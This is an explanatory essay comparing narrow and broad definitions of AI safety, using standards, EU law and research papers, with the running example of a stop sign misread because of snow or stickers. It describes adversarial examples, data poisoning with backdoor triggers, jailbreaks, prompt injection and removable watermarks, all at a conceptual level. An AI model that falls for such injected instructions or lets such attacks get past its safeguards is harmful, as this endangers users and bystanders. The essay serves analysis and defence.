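# How definitions of AI safety treat adversarial attack

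## What safety, security and attack mean for a learned system

Safety and security engineering both aim to prevent bad outcomes. Safety engineers work mainly on accidents, such as a brake wearing out or a nurse entering the wrong drug dose. Security engineers protect a system against people who deliberately try to misuse, alter, disable or copy it. Work on artificial intelligence inherited both words, and researchers, companies and governments disagree about where safety stops and security starts. Many definitions and tests of AI safety cover accidents and leave deliberate manipulation to security. In this narrow sense, safety is freedom from intolerable risk of unintended harm. Other texts use the word in a broad sense, to mean freedom from intolerable risk of harm, whether an accident or an attack causes it.

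The difference can affect what regulation covers. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a group of academics call for regulation of "AI safety", assuming that the phrase includes attacks. Policymakers who are used to separating safety from security then write rules that cover only accidents, although nobody decided to exclude attacks.

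### Harm, hazard and risk

The vocabulary of safety usually starts from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for committees that draft standards for products and systems of every kind. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where the tolerable level is what society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. A safe product can therefore still cause harm, and Guide 51 calls it a misunderstanding to think that "safe" means protected from all hazards.

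Suppose wet snow covers part of a stop sign, and a self-driving car's software reads it as a speed limit, so the car drives on through the junction. The hazard is the car crossing without stopping, and the harm is injury to anyone in its way. The probability of harm depends on how many people use the junction, how often snow leads to a misreading, and whether another driver has time to brake. If the risk exceeds the tolerable level, the makers have to reduce it. Under Guide 51, they should first try a design that removes the hazard or reduces the risk, then guards and protective devices, and only then information for the user.

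Now suppose there is no snow, but somebody has put stickers on the sign, having worked out where to place them so that the software reads it as a speed limit. The junction, the misreading and the collision are the same. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) notes that attacks of this kind have worked on real image classifiers, but a thought experiment is enough to raise the question of definition.

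Guide 51 does not answer this question. Its definitions neither mention attackers nor exclude them, because harm counts whatever its cause. The nearest term is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The examples given are the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities, not sabotage. The term also covers only people who use the product, and the person with the stickers is not using the car.

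### Attackers, assets and vulnerabilities

In security analysis, an asset is anything that somebody has reason to protect, such as a customer database or a working service. An attacker of an AI system is a person or program that chooses inputs or data to make the system fail. Before designing a defence, engineers write a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

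A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. Ladkin's *The Notion of Security Risk* defines a software vulnerability more exactly, as a mechanism that lets a program enter a bad state, from which it makes the system behave in a way that results in harm. An exploit is a means of putting the program into that state on purpose. The definition does not require that anyone know of the vulnerability. A program may also enter the bad state "in the wild", without anyone trying to cause it, and safety engineers can ask how often that happens. The stickers on the sign are an exploit for the same weakness that snow triggers by accident.

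Security specialists traditionally aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) applies these terms to AI. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can get at the data, the algorithm and the model, integrity means that only authorised people can modify the system, and availability means that authorised people can reach it when they need it. The definition of integrity fits the stickers badly, because whoever placed them modified a road sign and never touched the car, its software or its data. Yet the paper classes attacks of this sort as attacks on integrity. It also records, for each of eleven kinds of deliberate failure, whether the attacker breaks a rule of access in the traditional technical sense. In seven of them the attacker breaks no such rule, but sends the system an input, as any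 user might, and the system processes it. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for the US standards agency NIST, suit such cases better by defining an integrity violation as one that forces an AI system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce outputs that match the attacker's objectives.

English has separate words for safety and security, but most languages use one word for both, as Spiekermann points out. German has *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. Qi and colleagues add the Chinese *anquan* and the Russian *bezopasnost*. The French word is *sécurité*, and Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, complains that it confuses even well-informed readers. French engineers sometimes add a second noun to distinguish the meanings, *innocuité* (harmlessness) for safety and *confidentialité* for security.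 Zhao (赵, 2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security, a word Chinese speakers already use for the protection of people and premises. Zhao opens with the UK government's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that disappears in Chinese if a translator renders both words as *anquan*.

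In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared how engineers define "safety" and "security" in power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between the sectors.

### Behaviour that comes from data

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes rules such as "if the shape is red and has eight sides, stop." The makers of a learned system instead write a general program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. They collect examples, such as photographs of road signs, each labelled with the right answer, and run a training procedure that gradually changes the parameters until the program's answers on the examples are close to the correct ones. The trained program is called a model.

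The model's rule for stop signs exists only as those numbers, and its makers may not know what the rule is. It may depend on the eight sides, a patch of red at a certain height, or the white border that snow can cover. As long as these features appear together in the training photographs, a rule based on any of them will give the right answers, and nothing in the training procedure particularly favors the one a person would have chosen.

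This is why a learned system can fail with no fault in its code. When the car misreads the snowy sign, the processor has computed correctly and every line of the program has run as written. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe such an outcome as "formally correct but completely unsafe". Car engineers had met this problem before and have a standard for it, ISO 21448. Zhao cites it as where safety engineering deals with risk from limited performance, even when nothing has malfunctioned.

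Chatbots are trained in much the same way, on text instead of photographs. A language model first learns general patterns from an enormous body of writing, and its makers then train it further on chosen examples. Qi and colleagues explain that, to make a model refuse dangerous requests, its makers collect many such requests and adjust the model so that it becomes less likely to comply with them. Refusal is therefore another learned tendency, and it can fail on a request that resembles none of the examples, much as the sign reader can fail on a sign unlike any in its photographs.

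### Average error and worst error

Three formulas express the difference between the snow and the stickers. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input such as a picture of a sign, and $y$ for the right answer. Let the loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ be 1 if the model gets the picture wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Let $P$ be the training distribution, meaning the mix of scenes from which the training pictures came, each in its proper proportion. The expected error on the training distribution is

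$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

$R_P$ is the chance that the model is wrong about a picture drawn at random from $P$. Suppose the makers filmed in a mild climate and this chance is one in ten thousand.

The car then goes on sale in a country with hard winters. Engineers call a difference between the data on which they trained a model and the data it meets in use a distribution shift. If $Q$ is the mix of scenes on winter roads, the expected error after the shift is

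$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Only the pictures have changed. The error rate may now be one in a hundred, which is far worse, but it is still an average weighted by how often each scene occurs. Engineers can estimate it by driving in winter and counting mistakes.

For the stickers they need a different quantity. Let $A$ be an allowed set of inputs, say every picture of this sign with up to four stickers on it. The error on the worst input in the set is

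$$R_{\max}(f) = \max_{(x,y)\in A} \ell(f(x), y)$$

How often an arrangement of stickers occurs by chance no longer matters. If one arrangement out of billions makes the model misread the sign, $R_{\max}$ is 1, because an attacker who finds that arrangement will use it. Researchers who test a model on many pictures usually look for the worst permitted alteration of each picture and then average the results, which gives a figure between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues describe the defender's task as a minimax game, in which the defender tries to minimize the largest loss an adversary can inflict.

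If every scene in $Q$ also lies in $A$, the average-case error $R_Q$ cannot exceed the worst-case error $R_{\max}$, so a model with no worst-case error has no average-case error either. But the average can be tiny even when the worst case is 1. $R_{\max}$ also depends on how the engineers choose $A$, which is part of their threat model. The set above includes a sign with four stickers, but not one with five or one covered in snow. A model that withstands every permitted arrangement of stickers could therefore still fail on a snow-covered sign.

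The word "robustness", for the ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions change, is used on both sides of this distinction. Qi and colleagues list robustness to distribution shift as one of the qualities that make a system safe to use, which is a matter of $R_Q$. Vassilev and colleagues use the word for the ability to withstand attacks, which is closer to $R_{\max}$. When a company calls its model robust, readers need to know which of these it measured.

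### Attacks and their innocent counterparts

An attacker can target a learned system through the inputs it receives in use or through the data it learns from. The table pairs each of four common attacks with an unplanned event that looks much the same.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Innocent counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Chooses or alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, as with the stickers | Unusual input: snow on the sign |
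| Data poisoning | Inserts training data that makes the resulting model misbehave | Mislabelled data: a tired worker tags stop signs as speed limits |
| Jailbreak | Writes a prompt to make a model produce what its makers trained it to refuse | Odd phrasing: a user's clumsy wording gets an answer that a plain request would not |
| Prompt injection | Places text in material that a model reads, so that the model treats it as an instruction | A document that happens to contain instructions: an email that ends "please forward this to the whole team" |

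Poisoning a small share of the data can do a lot of damage. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, in which malicious records at a rate of 8 percent changed the dose by about 75 percent for half of the patients. A poisoner can also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour only when a certain trigger appears, so the model may seem normal until then. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, a small square of white pixels makes an image model return the label the attacker wants.

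Prompt injection is possible because an application typically combines its own instructions and any document the user supplies into one prompt, and the model has only its training to help it distinguish instructions from content. The email about forwarding can therefore mislead an AI assistant even though its author was writing to a colleague.

Reference works differ on whether to cover unintended failures as well as attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues list eleven failures caused by attackers and six unintended ones, including distribution shift and images that are tilted, zoomed or noisy, because they wanted engineers, lawyers and policymakers to share one vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues catalogue only attacks and exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy.

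### Three bases for a line

One way to separate safety from security is by intent. Menon and Vidalis describe safety as protection from accidental failures that result in harm, and security as protection of a system from malicious attack. To classify an event this way, an investigator has to find out whether somebody meant it to happen.

A second basis is harm, whatever its cause, which applies Guide 51's definition literally. If the risk of a collision at the junction is higher than society tolerates, the car is unsafe, and the investigator can establish this without knowing how the sign became unreadable. Security remains a separate skill, but security failures count as safety failures whenever they lead to harm.

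Another way to distinguish safety from security is by what each protects. Electropedia, the IEC's vocabulary, defines *safety* as "freedom from unacceptable risk to the outside" from the units under consideration. On this reading, safety concerns the people and things around a system, while security concerns the system itself. Qi and colleagues apply the same division to AI.

Snow on the sign is a safety problem on any of these bases. A thief who copies the car's model and sells it commits a security breach on all of them, since the junction is no more dangerous than before. The classification of the stickers depends on the basis used. They are a security problem if the test is intent, but a safety problem if the test is harm, because they make the car unsafe just as the snow did. If the test is the thing protected, they are both a safety problem for the pedestrian on the crossing and a security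 problem for the software that reads the sign.

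## The view that attacks belong to security, not safety

In the narrow sense, safety deals with unintended harm and leaves deliberate attacks to security. Safety engineers would then handle a car that drives through a junction because of snow on the stop sign, while security engineers would handle one that does so because someone put stickers on the sign. People who hold this view argue that accidents and attacks have different causes, require different mathematics and expertise, and have different remedies, so a single field that took on both would do neither well. They can hold this view without thinking that attacks matter less than accidents.

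### A checksum and a key

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, state the view in full. They define AI safety as a system's capacity to avoid unintended harm when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain, and AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks. Under these definitions, distribution shift is a safety problem, while adversarial examples, data poisoning, prompt injection and jailbreaks are security problems.

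Their main illustration comes from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message $m$ over a noisy line, together with a checksum $S = \mathrm{CRC}(m)$, a short number that anyone can compute from the message using a public rule. Bob receives a message $m'$, which may differ from $m$, and checks whether $\mathrm{CRC}(m') = S$. Noise flips bits independently of the rule, so a randomly garbled message matches a 32-bit checksum only about once in four billion times.

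Now suppose Eve controls the line. She writes a different message, computes its checksum by the same public rule and sends Bob both, so his check always succeeds. A longer checksum would not help, because Eve could compute that too. Alice needs a message authentication code, $S = \mathrm{MAC}(m, k)$, which depends on a secret key $k$ that only she and Bob know. Without the key, Eve cannot work out the right code for her message.

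This is a strong argument. The checksum almost always works against noise but never against Eve, so its expected error on noise is tiny while its worst-case error is 1. Alice therefore learns nothing about Eve from the checksum's record on noise. She needs a threat model to defend herself, and she cannot get one by measuring the line.

The example is less convincing as a guide to learned systems. A message authentication code also catches noise, since a garbled message will not match its code, so Bob can use it for both jobs without knowing whether noise or Eve changed the message. Moreover, a stop sign shares no secret key with the car. Lin and colleagues list adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked inputs, as a defence against adversarial examples, and they list training on human feedback as a safety method. Both methods use examples to adjust the same model's parameters,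 so they are much more alike than a checksum and a key. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether the two methods help or hinder each other.

### The practical case for two fields

Lin and colleagues also expect practical benefits from the division. A funder can see how much of its money goes to accidents and how much to attacks. A regulator can require testing before release to address accidents, and cybersecurity standards and incident response plans to address attacks. The two aims also sometimes conflict. Engineers looking for accidental faults want to be able to inspect a model's workings, but that openness may also help attackers find its weaknesses. Heavy adversarial training may make a model less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. If a company reports safety and security under one heading, readers may not notice when one improves and the other gets worse.

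*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) makes a more general argument for keeping categories apart. Fearnley and Habli take the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of words for harm. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children against someone weaker, but now also covers adults' conduct at work and acts that are unintended or happen only once. Fearnley and Habli find that "safety" has widened in the same two directions since people began to apply it to AI. It has spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as low mood after long conversations with a chatbot.

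They don't judge whether this change is progress, but they see costs in it. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who lose their jobs. They warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept could become too broad to use. Even an imperfect boundary between fields can help people decide who is responsible for what, which methods to use and how to organise research.

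This supports leaving attacks out only indirectly. Fearnley and Habli describe a widening in the kind and severity of harm that safety covers, whereas attacks raise a question about the cause of harm. Their baseline is the older engineering sense of safety, which, like the definition in Guide 51, doesn't mention intent. If stickers cause a car to hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian suffers the sort of harm that safety engineers have always tried to prevent. Fearnley and Habli themselves list adversarial attacks among the ordinary research topics of AI safety.

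Lin and colleagues call security a prerequisite for safety, because an attacker who hijacks a car can crash it, and they recommend joint teams and tests that look for both kinds of failure. They also count a model's excessive trust in its inputs as a safety flaw, which attackers exploit through prompt injection. Their distinction has an odd result for chatbots, because the same harmful instructions, given to the same person, can count as either kind of failure. Giving them in answer to a plain request is a safety failure, but giving them after the user has disguised the request is a security failure.

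### How AI research came to leave attacks out

The narrow sense has an influential precedent in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written mostly by researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI. The paper is about accidents in machine learning, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design. It describes five problems, with a cleaning robot as the running example. The robot might knock over a vase while crossing a room, or avoid looking at a mess because it is rewarded for seeing none. The fifth problem is distribution shift, as when habits the robot learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

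The introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists security among other concerns about AI, alongside privacy, fairness, economics and military use. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on it. They were choosing a topic for one paper and did not argue that an attack could not be a safety problem. But they noted that people often called accident risk "AI safety" in public discussion, and later writers treated their choice of topic as a boundary between safety and security.

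Some work on self-driving cars explicitly distinguishes safety from security. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) separates "safety hazards", caused by natural disturbances such as fog, from "security hazards", caused by an attacker exploiting a vulnerability, and leaves most security hazards to future work. In a chapter of *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), Nikhil Kapoor wrote more tentatively that resistance to adversarial examples "might be more of a security issue than a safety issue", whereas resistance to bad weather and sensor noise was highly relevant to safety. The chapter still covers training methods for both under the name of robust training.

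In 2023 the boundary between safety and security affected who could get research money. The US National Science Foundation, with the charitable funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered $20 million over two years for work on safe learning systems. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), required systems that withstand extreme events and rigorous evidence of their safety, from mathematical proof or experiment. Applicants had to show safety in realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" operating environments. However, the call stated that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope."

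Two years later, *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) described a different usage, in which people in machine learning often equate safety with robustness to altered inputs, including adversarial images, jailbreaks and voices that impersonate someone else. The report criticises research on this robustness for its artificial threat models. Many image studies let the attacker make only small changes to the pixels, whereas real disturbances come from rain, fog or people who alter the scene. That criticism gives the narrow view some support, since research on artificial attacks may have crowded out research on disturbances such as bad weather.

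### Attackers in the engineering standards

Engineering standards matter more than research papers to a company that has to show a regulator its product is safe, because compliance with them is often the evidence. The most general standard is IEC 61508 (2010), which covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronic systems working correctly. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* sets out the clauses that concern attackers.

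Clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508 requires engineers to identify hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, reasonably foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". Under its scope clause, however, the standard sets no requirements for security policies or services. If an attack is foreseeable, engineers "should" analyse the threat and then the system's vulnerabilities, with guidance from a separate series of security standards. Standards use "shall" for requirements, so "should" makes this analysis only a recommendation.

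Safety engineers must at least take notice of attacks, because an attack can undermine an assumption in their safety analysis, and only they are in a position to correct it. For example, an intruder who gets into a chemical reactor's control system can overheat the reactor by letting in more of the reacting chemicals. If the engineers expected overheating once a year and the intruder causes it daily, their calculation of the risk is wrong. The intruder could also tamper with the temperature sensors so that the emergency shutdown never starts.

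IEC 61511 (2016), a standard for process plants derived from IEC 61508, goes further by requiring users to assess security risks to the systems that keep a plant safe and to design those systems to withstand the risks they find. The assessment must cover both intentional attacks and unintended events caused by human error. A security event under IEC 61511 can therefore be an accident, which conflicts with any distinction between safety and security based on intent.

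For cars, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), draws a tighter boundary than IEC 61508, which lists both foreseeable misuse and malevolent action. ISO 21448 covers limited performance, bad specifications and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls "feature abuse". The standard presumably covers a driver who trusts the steering assistant too much and stops watching the road, but not one who disables the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel.

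The scope statement of ISO 21448 does not settle whether the standard covers the stickers on the stop sign. They are not feature abuse, because the person who put them there is not using the car. It is at least doubtful that they are a cybersecurity threat, because that person has not touched the car's computers. If they are not one, the misreading is simply poor performance by the sign reader, which is the standard's main subject.

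ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers harm from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the parts of a car that use AI. Its scope statement neither includes nor excludes attacks, but a misread sign is an insufficient output whether or not an attack caused it. ISO lists both car documents for revision, so the wording may change.

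ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, a working draft that applied to AI in every industry, came closer to the broad sense. Its scope included general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. ISO/IEC deleted the project under that number in May 2024.

The security side has its own standard, ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026. It gives guidance on at least a dozen kinds of deliberate attack on AI systems, including data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft. According to the commentary in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard largely disregards accidental causes such as design flaws and bugs. It also takes the viewpoint of the system's owner. The commentary notes that it does not address hackers and spammers who use an AI system to learn new techniques, because the harm falls on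 other people.

That leaves a gap when standards writers on each side exclude what they consider the other's responsibility. Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a fraud. A safety team that uses the narrow definition will pass the case to security because the attack was deliberate. A security team that works from ISO/IEC 27090, the dedicated security standard, may find that the model was not stolen, poisoned or put out of service, and that the victim has no connection to the company. Lin and colleagues would still assign the case to security, but the standard offers that team little help with the victim's loss.

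### Attacks on software and attacks on models

ISO and IEC had already published a technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469 (2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted as an Indian standard. Clause 8.5 divides attacks by what they do to the system. In the first kind, an input disrupts how the software runs, for example by overflowing the memory a program has set aside. TR 5469 leaves these attacks to the usual information security standards, which engineers can use to deal with them.

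In the second kind of attack, the software runs as it should but the model computes the wrong answer. Stickers on physical objects are an example, and the clause mentions that researchers have shown this method to work. According to TR 5469, existing standards for systems without AI are not enough for this kind of attack, which is why a document on safety covers it. TR 5469 also refers to "adversarial examples of natural origin", explaining that a hardware failure or noise in the input can sometimes shift a model's output too. A separate clause on data drift covers ordinary changes in the data, such as a new season or a replaced sensor.

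The phrase "of natural origin" fits poorly with the narrow view. If an adversarial example can arise without an adversary, the term describes a relation between an input and a model, regardless of anyone's intent.

Other parts of the clause support separating security from safety. One note limits the document to keeping a system functionally safe while an AI-specific threat is present, and leaves control of the malicious act itself to others. Another states that properties which ensure resilience to adversarial attack "are contradictory to" those which ensure functional safety, and leaves the conflict to a higher-level decision about whether the system is suitable. The notes give no example, but a familiar one from buildings is a fire door, where a lock that keeps intruders out can also block an escape route. The second note is too strong as a general statement about AI, because the same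 clause recommends a supervisory function that takes over whenever it detects a safety problem, and such a function can work whatever the cause.

TR 5469 also describes when engineers may omit protection against attacks. They should first work out how an attack would affect safety and who could carry it out. Omitting the protection may be appropriate if the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers. One example is perhaps a machine that someone could fool only to hurt themselves. Public roads and railways don't meet this condition, because an attack there could hurt other people.

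### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act writes the division into law for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide university admissions or loans, or form part of a medical device. Article 15(1) requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15(4), on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in itself or its environment. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires it to be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" try to exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the cybersecurity measures must address data poisoning and adversarial examples.

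Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the two paragraphs as divided by intent, with 15(4) covering accidents such as the snow and 15(5) covering attacks such as the stickers. They also note that the wording is stricter for accidents, where a provider must do everything possible, than for attacks, where "resilient" is enough. A provider might therefore owe a pedestrian slightly less protection from the stickers than from the snow. Nolte and colleagues suggest the wording differs because faults are mostly within a provider's control, while attacks by outsiders are less so.

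Other parts of the law do not fit this reading. Recital 27, which explains the Act's purposes and is not strictly binding, counts resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance as part of "technical robustness". Nolte and colleagues trace this to the drafting history. The 2019 ethics guidelines, on which the Act builds, put resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and the European Commission's 2020 White Paper still listed it with robustness and accuracy. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity only in its 2021 draft law, and the recital appears to be left over from the earlier classification.

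The EU Cybersecurity Act, which predates the AI Act, uses "cybersecurity" to mean protection against cyberthreats of any cause, accidental or deliberate. The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement concerns deliberate attacks, and Nolte and colleagues write that the Act "artificially splits" the concept. Yet under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting this requirement, as far as the certificate covers it. A company may therefore satisfy a rule about deliberate attacks with a certificate from a scheme that also covers accidents.

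It is also unclear whether Article 15(5) covers jailbreaks. Nolte and colleagues place them nearer to cybersecurity than to robustness, which agrees with Lin and colleagues. But the article refers to "unauthorised third parties", and a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot has the provider's permission to use it. A court would have to decide whether that permission extends to jailbreak prompts.

Article 15(5) also distinguishes "AI-specific vulnerabilities" from system vulnerabilities in general, without defining either. Nolte and colleagues propose calling a vulnerability AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a program that follows human-written rules. The resulting division is close to the one in TR 5469 between attacks on models and attacks on software. To apply the test, an engineer needs to know how the system works but not what anyone intended.

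Companies will mostly meet these requirements through European standards, because a system that complies with an approved standard is presumed to comply with the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate standards being written by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The draft prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity. In early 2026 both were still working drafts that had not gone out for public comment. They were due to be finished in the last quarter of the year, although the Commission had originally asked for them by April 2025. The paper links the cybersecurity draft to Article 15(4), the robustness paragraph, which suggests that the division is easy to lose track of.

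*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Council of the EU gave final approval to the postponement on 29 June 2026. The paper adds that the Act devotes relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. The code of practice for providers of general-purpose models requires far more.

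### A safety case that argues attacks away

A railway project shows how engineers separate safety from security when they have to sign off a system. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) works through part of a safety case for a driverless regional train. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This part covers a track detector, a model that labels every pixel in a camera image as track or not track.

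Lack of robustness is one of the concerns that Schnitzer and colleagues have to rule out. They use the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, under which a robust system maintains its intended performance "under any circumstances", which, taken literally, includes sabotage. They split the concern into malicious attacks and natural variation, and exclude the attacks for two reasons. The project's risk analysis had found only a negligible likelihood that someone would create adversarial examples to hijack the train's behaviour. They also say that even academics question the benefit of testing and hardening a model against such attacks.

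The evidence they require for the two halves is very different. For natural variation, the team lists conditions such as sensor noise, poor light, dust on the lens, bad weather and partly hidden track. For each condition $i$ it assembles a set of images $D_i$ and requires

$$PI(D_i) \geq v_i$$

Here $PI$ is a performance score and $v_i$ is a threshold, fixed in advance, that accounts for how likely and how serious the condition is. The score is the overlap between the area the model marks as track and the true track area, divided by the total area the two cover. The team also searches for conditions that nobody anticipated and sets a threshold for those. For attacks, the team requires a written argument that robustness is unnecessary, which experts in safety, AI and railways must approve.

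The list of approvers includes no security specialist. This is a serious weakness by the narrow view's own standard, because its holders say that judging attackers takes separate expertise. Here, safety engineers and their colleagues decide that no attacker is worth worrying about. The risk analysis may have drawn on security advice, but the requirement does not ensure it. The argument also depends on how likely an attack is, and some security researchers doubt that an attack has a stable probability.

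The case is only a partial example of the view that attacks belong to security, because Schnitzer and colleagues list attacks under a safety concern instead of excluding them by definition. They then argue that the concern does not arise for this train, roughly as IEC 61508 allows when malevolent action is not reasonably foreseeable. If the facts changed, for instance if someone began to tamper with tracks in front of cameras, the argument would fail and the safety team would have to reopen the case. The procedure of a team that had excluded attacks by definition would not include this step.

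Other railway engineers have reached a different conclusion. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concerns railway applications and includes an attack on a model that classifies signals, treats adversarial examples as an obstacle to regulatory approval. It recommends certified defences, which come with a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the model's answer. One method limits how fast the model's scores can change as the image is altered. If the right answer leads the next by a margin $g$, and an alteration of size $r$ can reduce that lead by at most $Lr$, then no alteration smaller than $g/L$ can change the answer. If an attack succeeds with a larger alteration, the true limit is no higher than the size of that alteration. Engineers who use both the proof and the attack get a lower and an upper bound on the model's robustness to alterations of a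 given image, whereas the approvers of the track detector would have only a written argument.

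## The view that safety covers harm from any cause

In the broad sense, a system is safe only if its risk of harm is tolerable, whether the harm comes from an accident or an attack. The simplest argument for this view is that the victim suffers the same harm either way. If a car drives through a stop sign and breaks a pedestrian's leg, the fracture is the same whether snow or stickers made the sign unreadable. The police need to know who put the stickers there to decide whom to charge, but that person's motive does not help determine whether the car was fit for the road.

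Another argument is that testing a chatbot's safeguards only with plain questions leaves out the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Makers train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests because a few people would use the answers to do harm, and those people are also the most likely to reword a request after a refusal. If the chatbot refuses a plain question but answers a disguised one, the safeguard mostly stops people who were only curious.

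The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes two safeguards that people can undo. Watermarks are faint patterns that developers put into AI-generated images or text so that software can recognise the content later. They work almost perfectly if nobody tampers with them, but simple edits can remove them. Developers can also try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but their methods often only suppress it, so the model can seem harmless until someone brings the knowledge back.

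A safeguard that fails under attack can still be useful. The same report compares watermarks to fingerprints, which help detectives even though criminals can easily avoid leaving them. A sign reader that copes with snow but not with stickers also prevents collisions. The argument does show that when the people a safeguard should stop will attack it, its maker cannot judge it by tests that leave out attacks. This seems close to decisive for a chatbot's refusals, but it is weaker for something like the railway track detector, if nobody has a reason to attack it.

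### Losses first, causes last

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has developed a way of analysing systems that fits the broad sense of safety. Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, and it includes intentional events. Attackers plan such events, so "unplanned" presumably means unplanned by the people responsible for the system. Losses include deaths, property damage, pollution, failed missions and ruined reputations.

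Leveson gives a single definition for "hazard" and "vulnerability": a state of the system that will lead to a loss when conditions around it are at their worst. Write $s$ for a state of the system and $E$ for the set of surroundings it might meet. Let $L(s,e)$ be 1 if state $s$ in surroundings $e$ leads to a loss, and 0 if it does not. Then $s$ is hazardous if

$$\max_{e\in E} L(s,e) = 1$$

A car that fails to stop at an empty junction hurts nobody, but it is in a hazardous state because somebody could have been crossing. The state is hazardous however rarely people cross there, so in this respect the definition is closer to the worst-case error $R_{\max}$ than to the averages $R_P$ and $R_Q$. It applies equally whether the harm would come from bad luck or from an attacker who picks the moment.

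*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) turned this approach into a method for security teams. The method, STPA-Sec, extends an existing safety technique called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA-Sec aims to shift attention from threats to the structure that lets a system get into a state an attacker can use. This is a sensible place to begin because a company usually knows its own design much better than it knows its attackers.

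Slides by Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (2019) divide the method into four steps. First, the team defines the purpose of the analysis by agreeing which losses are unacceptable and which states of the system could lead to them. For the self-driving car, the losses are injury to anyone at the junction and damage to vehicles, and the hazardous state is the car entering the junction without having stopped. The designers can then set the constraint that the car must stop before it enters, without yet considering snow, stickers or anyone's intentions.

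Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, who or what carries them out, and what information comes back. The sign reader sends information about what is ahead to the driving software, the software commands the brakes and motor, and sensors report wheel speed. The diagram also includes the manufacturer, which sends out software updates and receives reports of near misses, and the road authority, which puts up the signs and is responsible for keeping them clean.

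In the third step, the team looks for commands that could put the car into the hazardous state. STPA looks for four kinds:

- a command that creates the hazard
- a necessary command that the controller never gives
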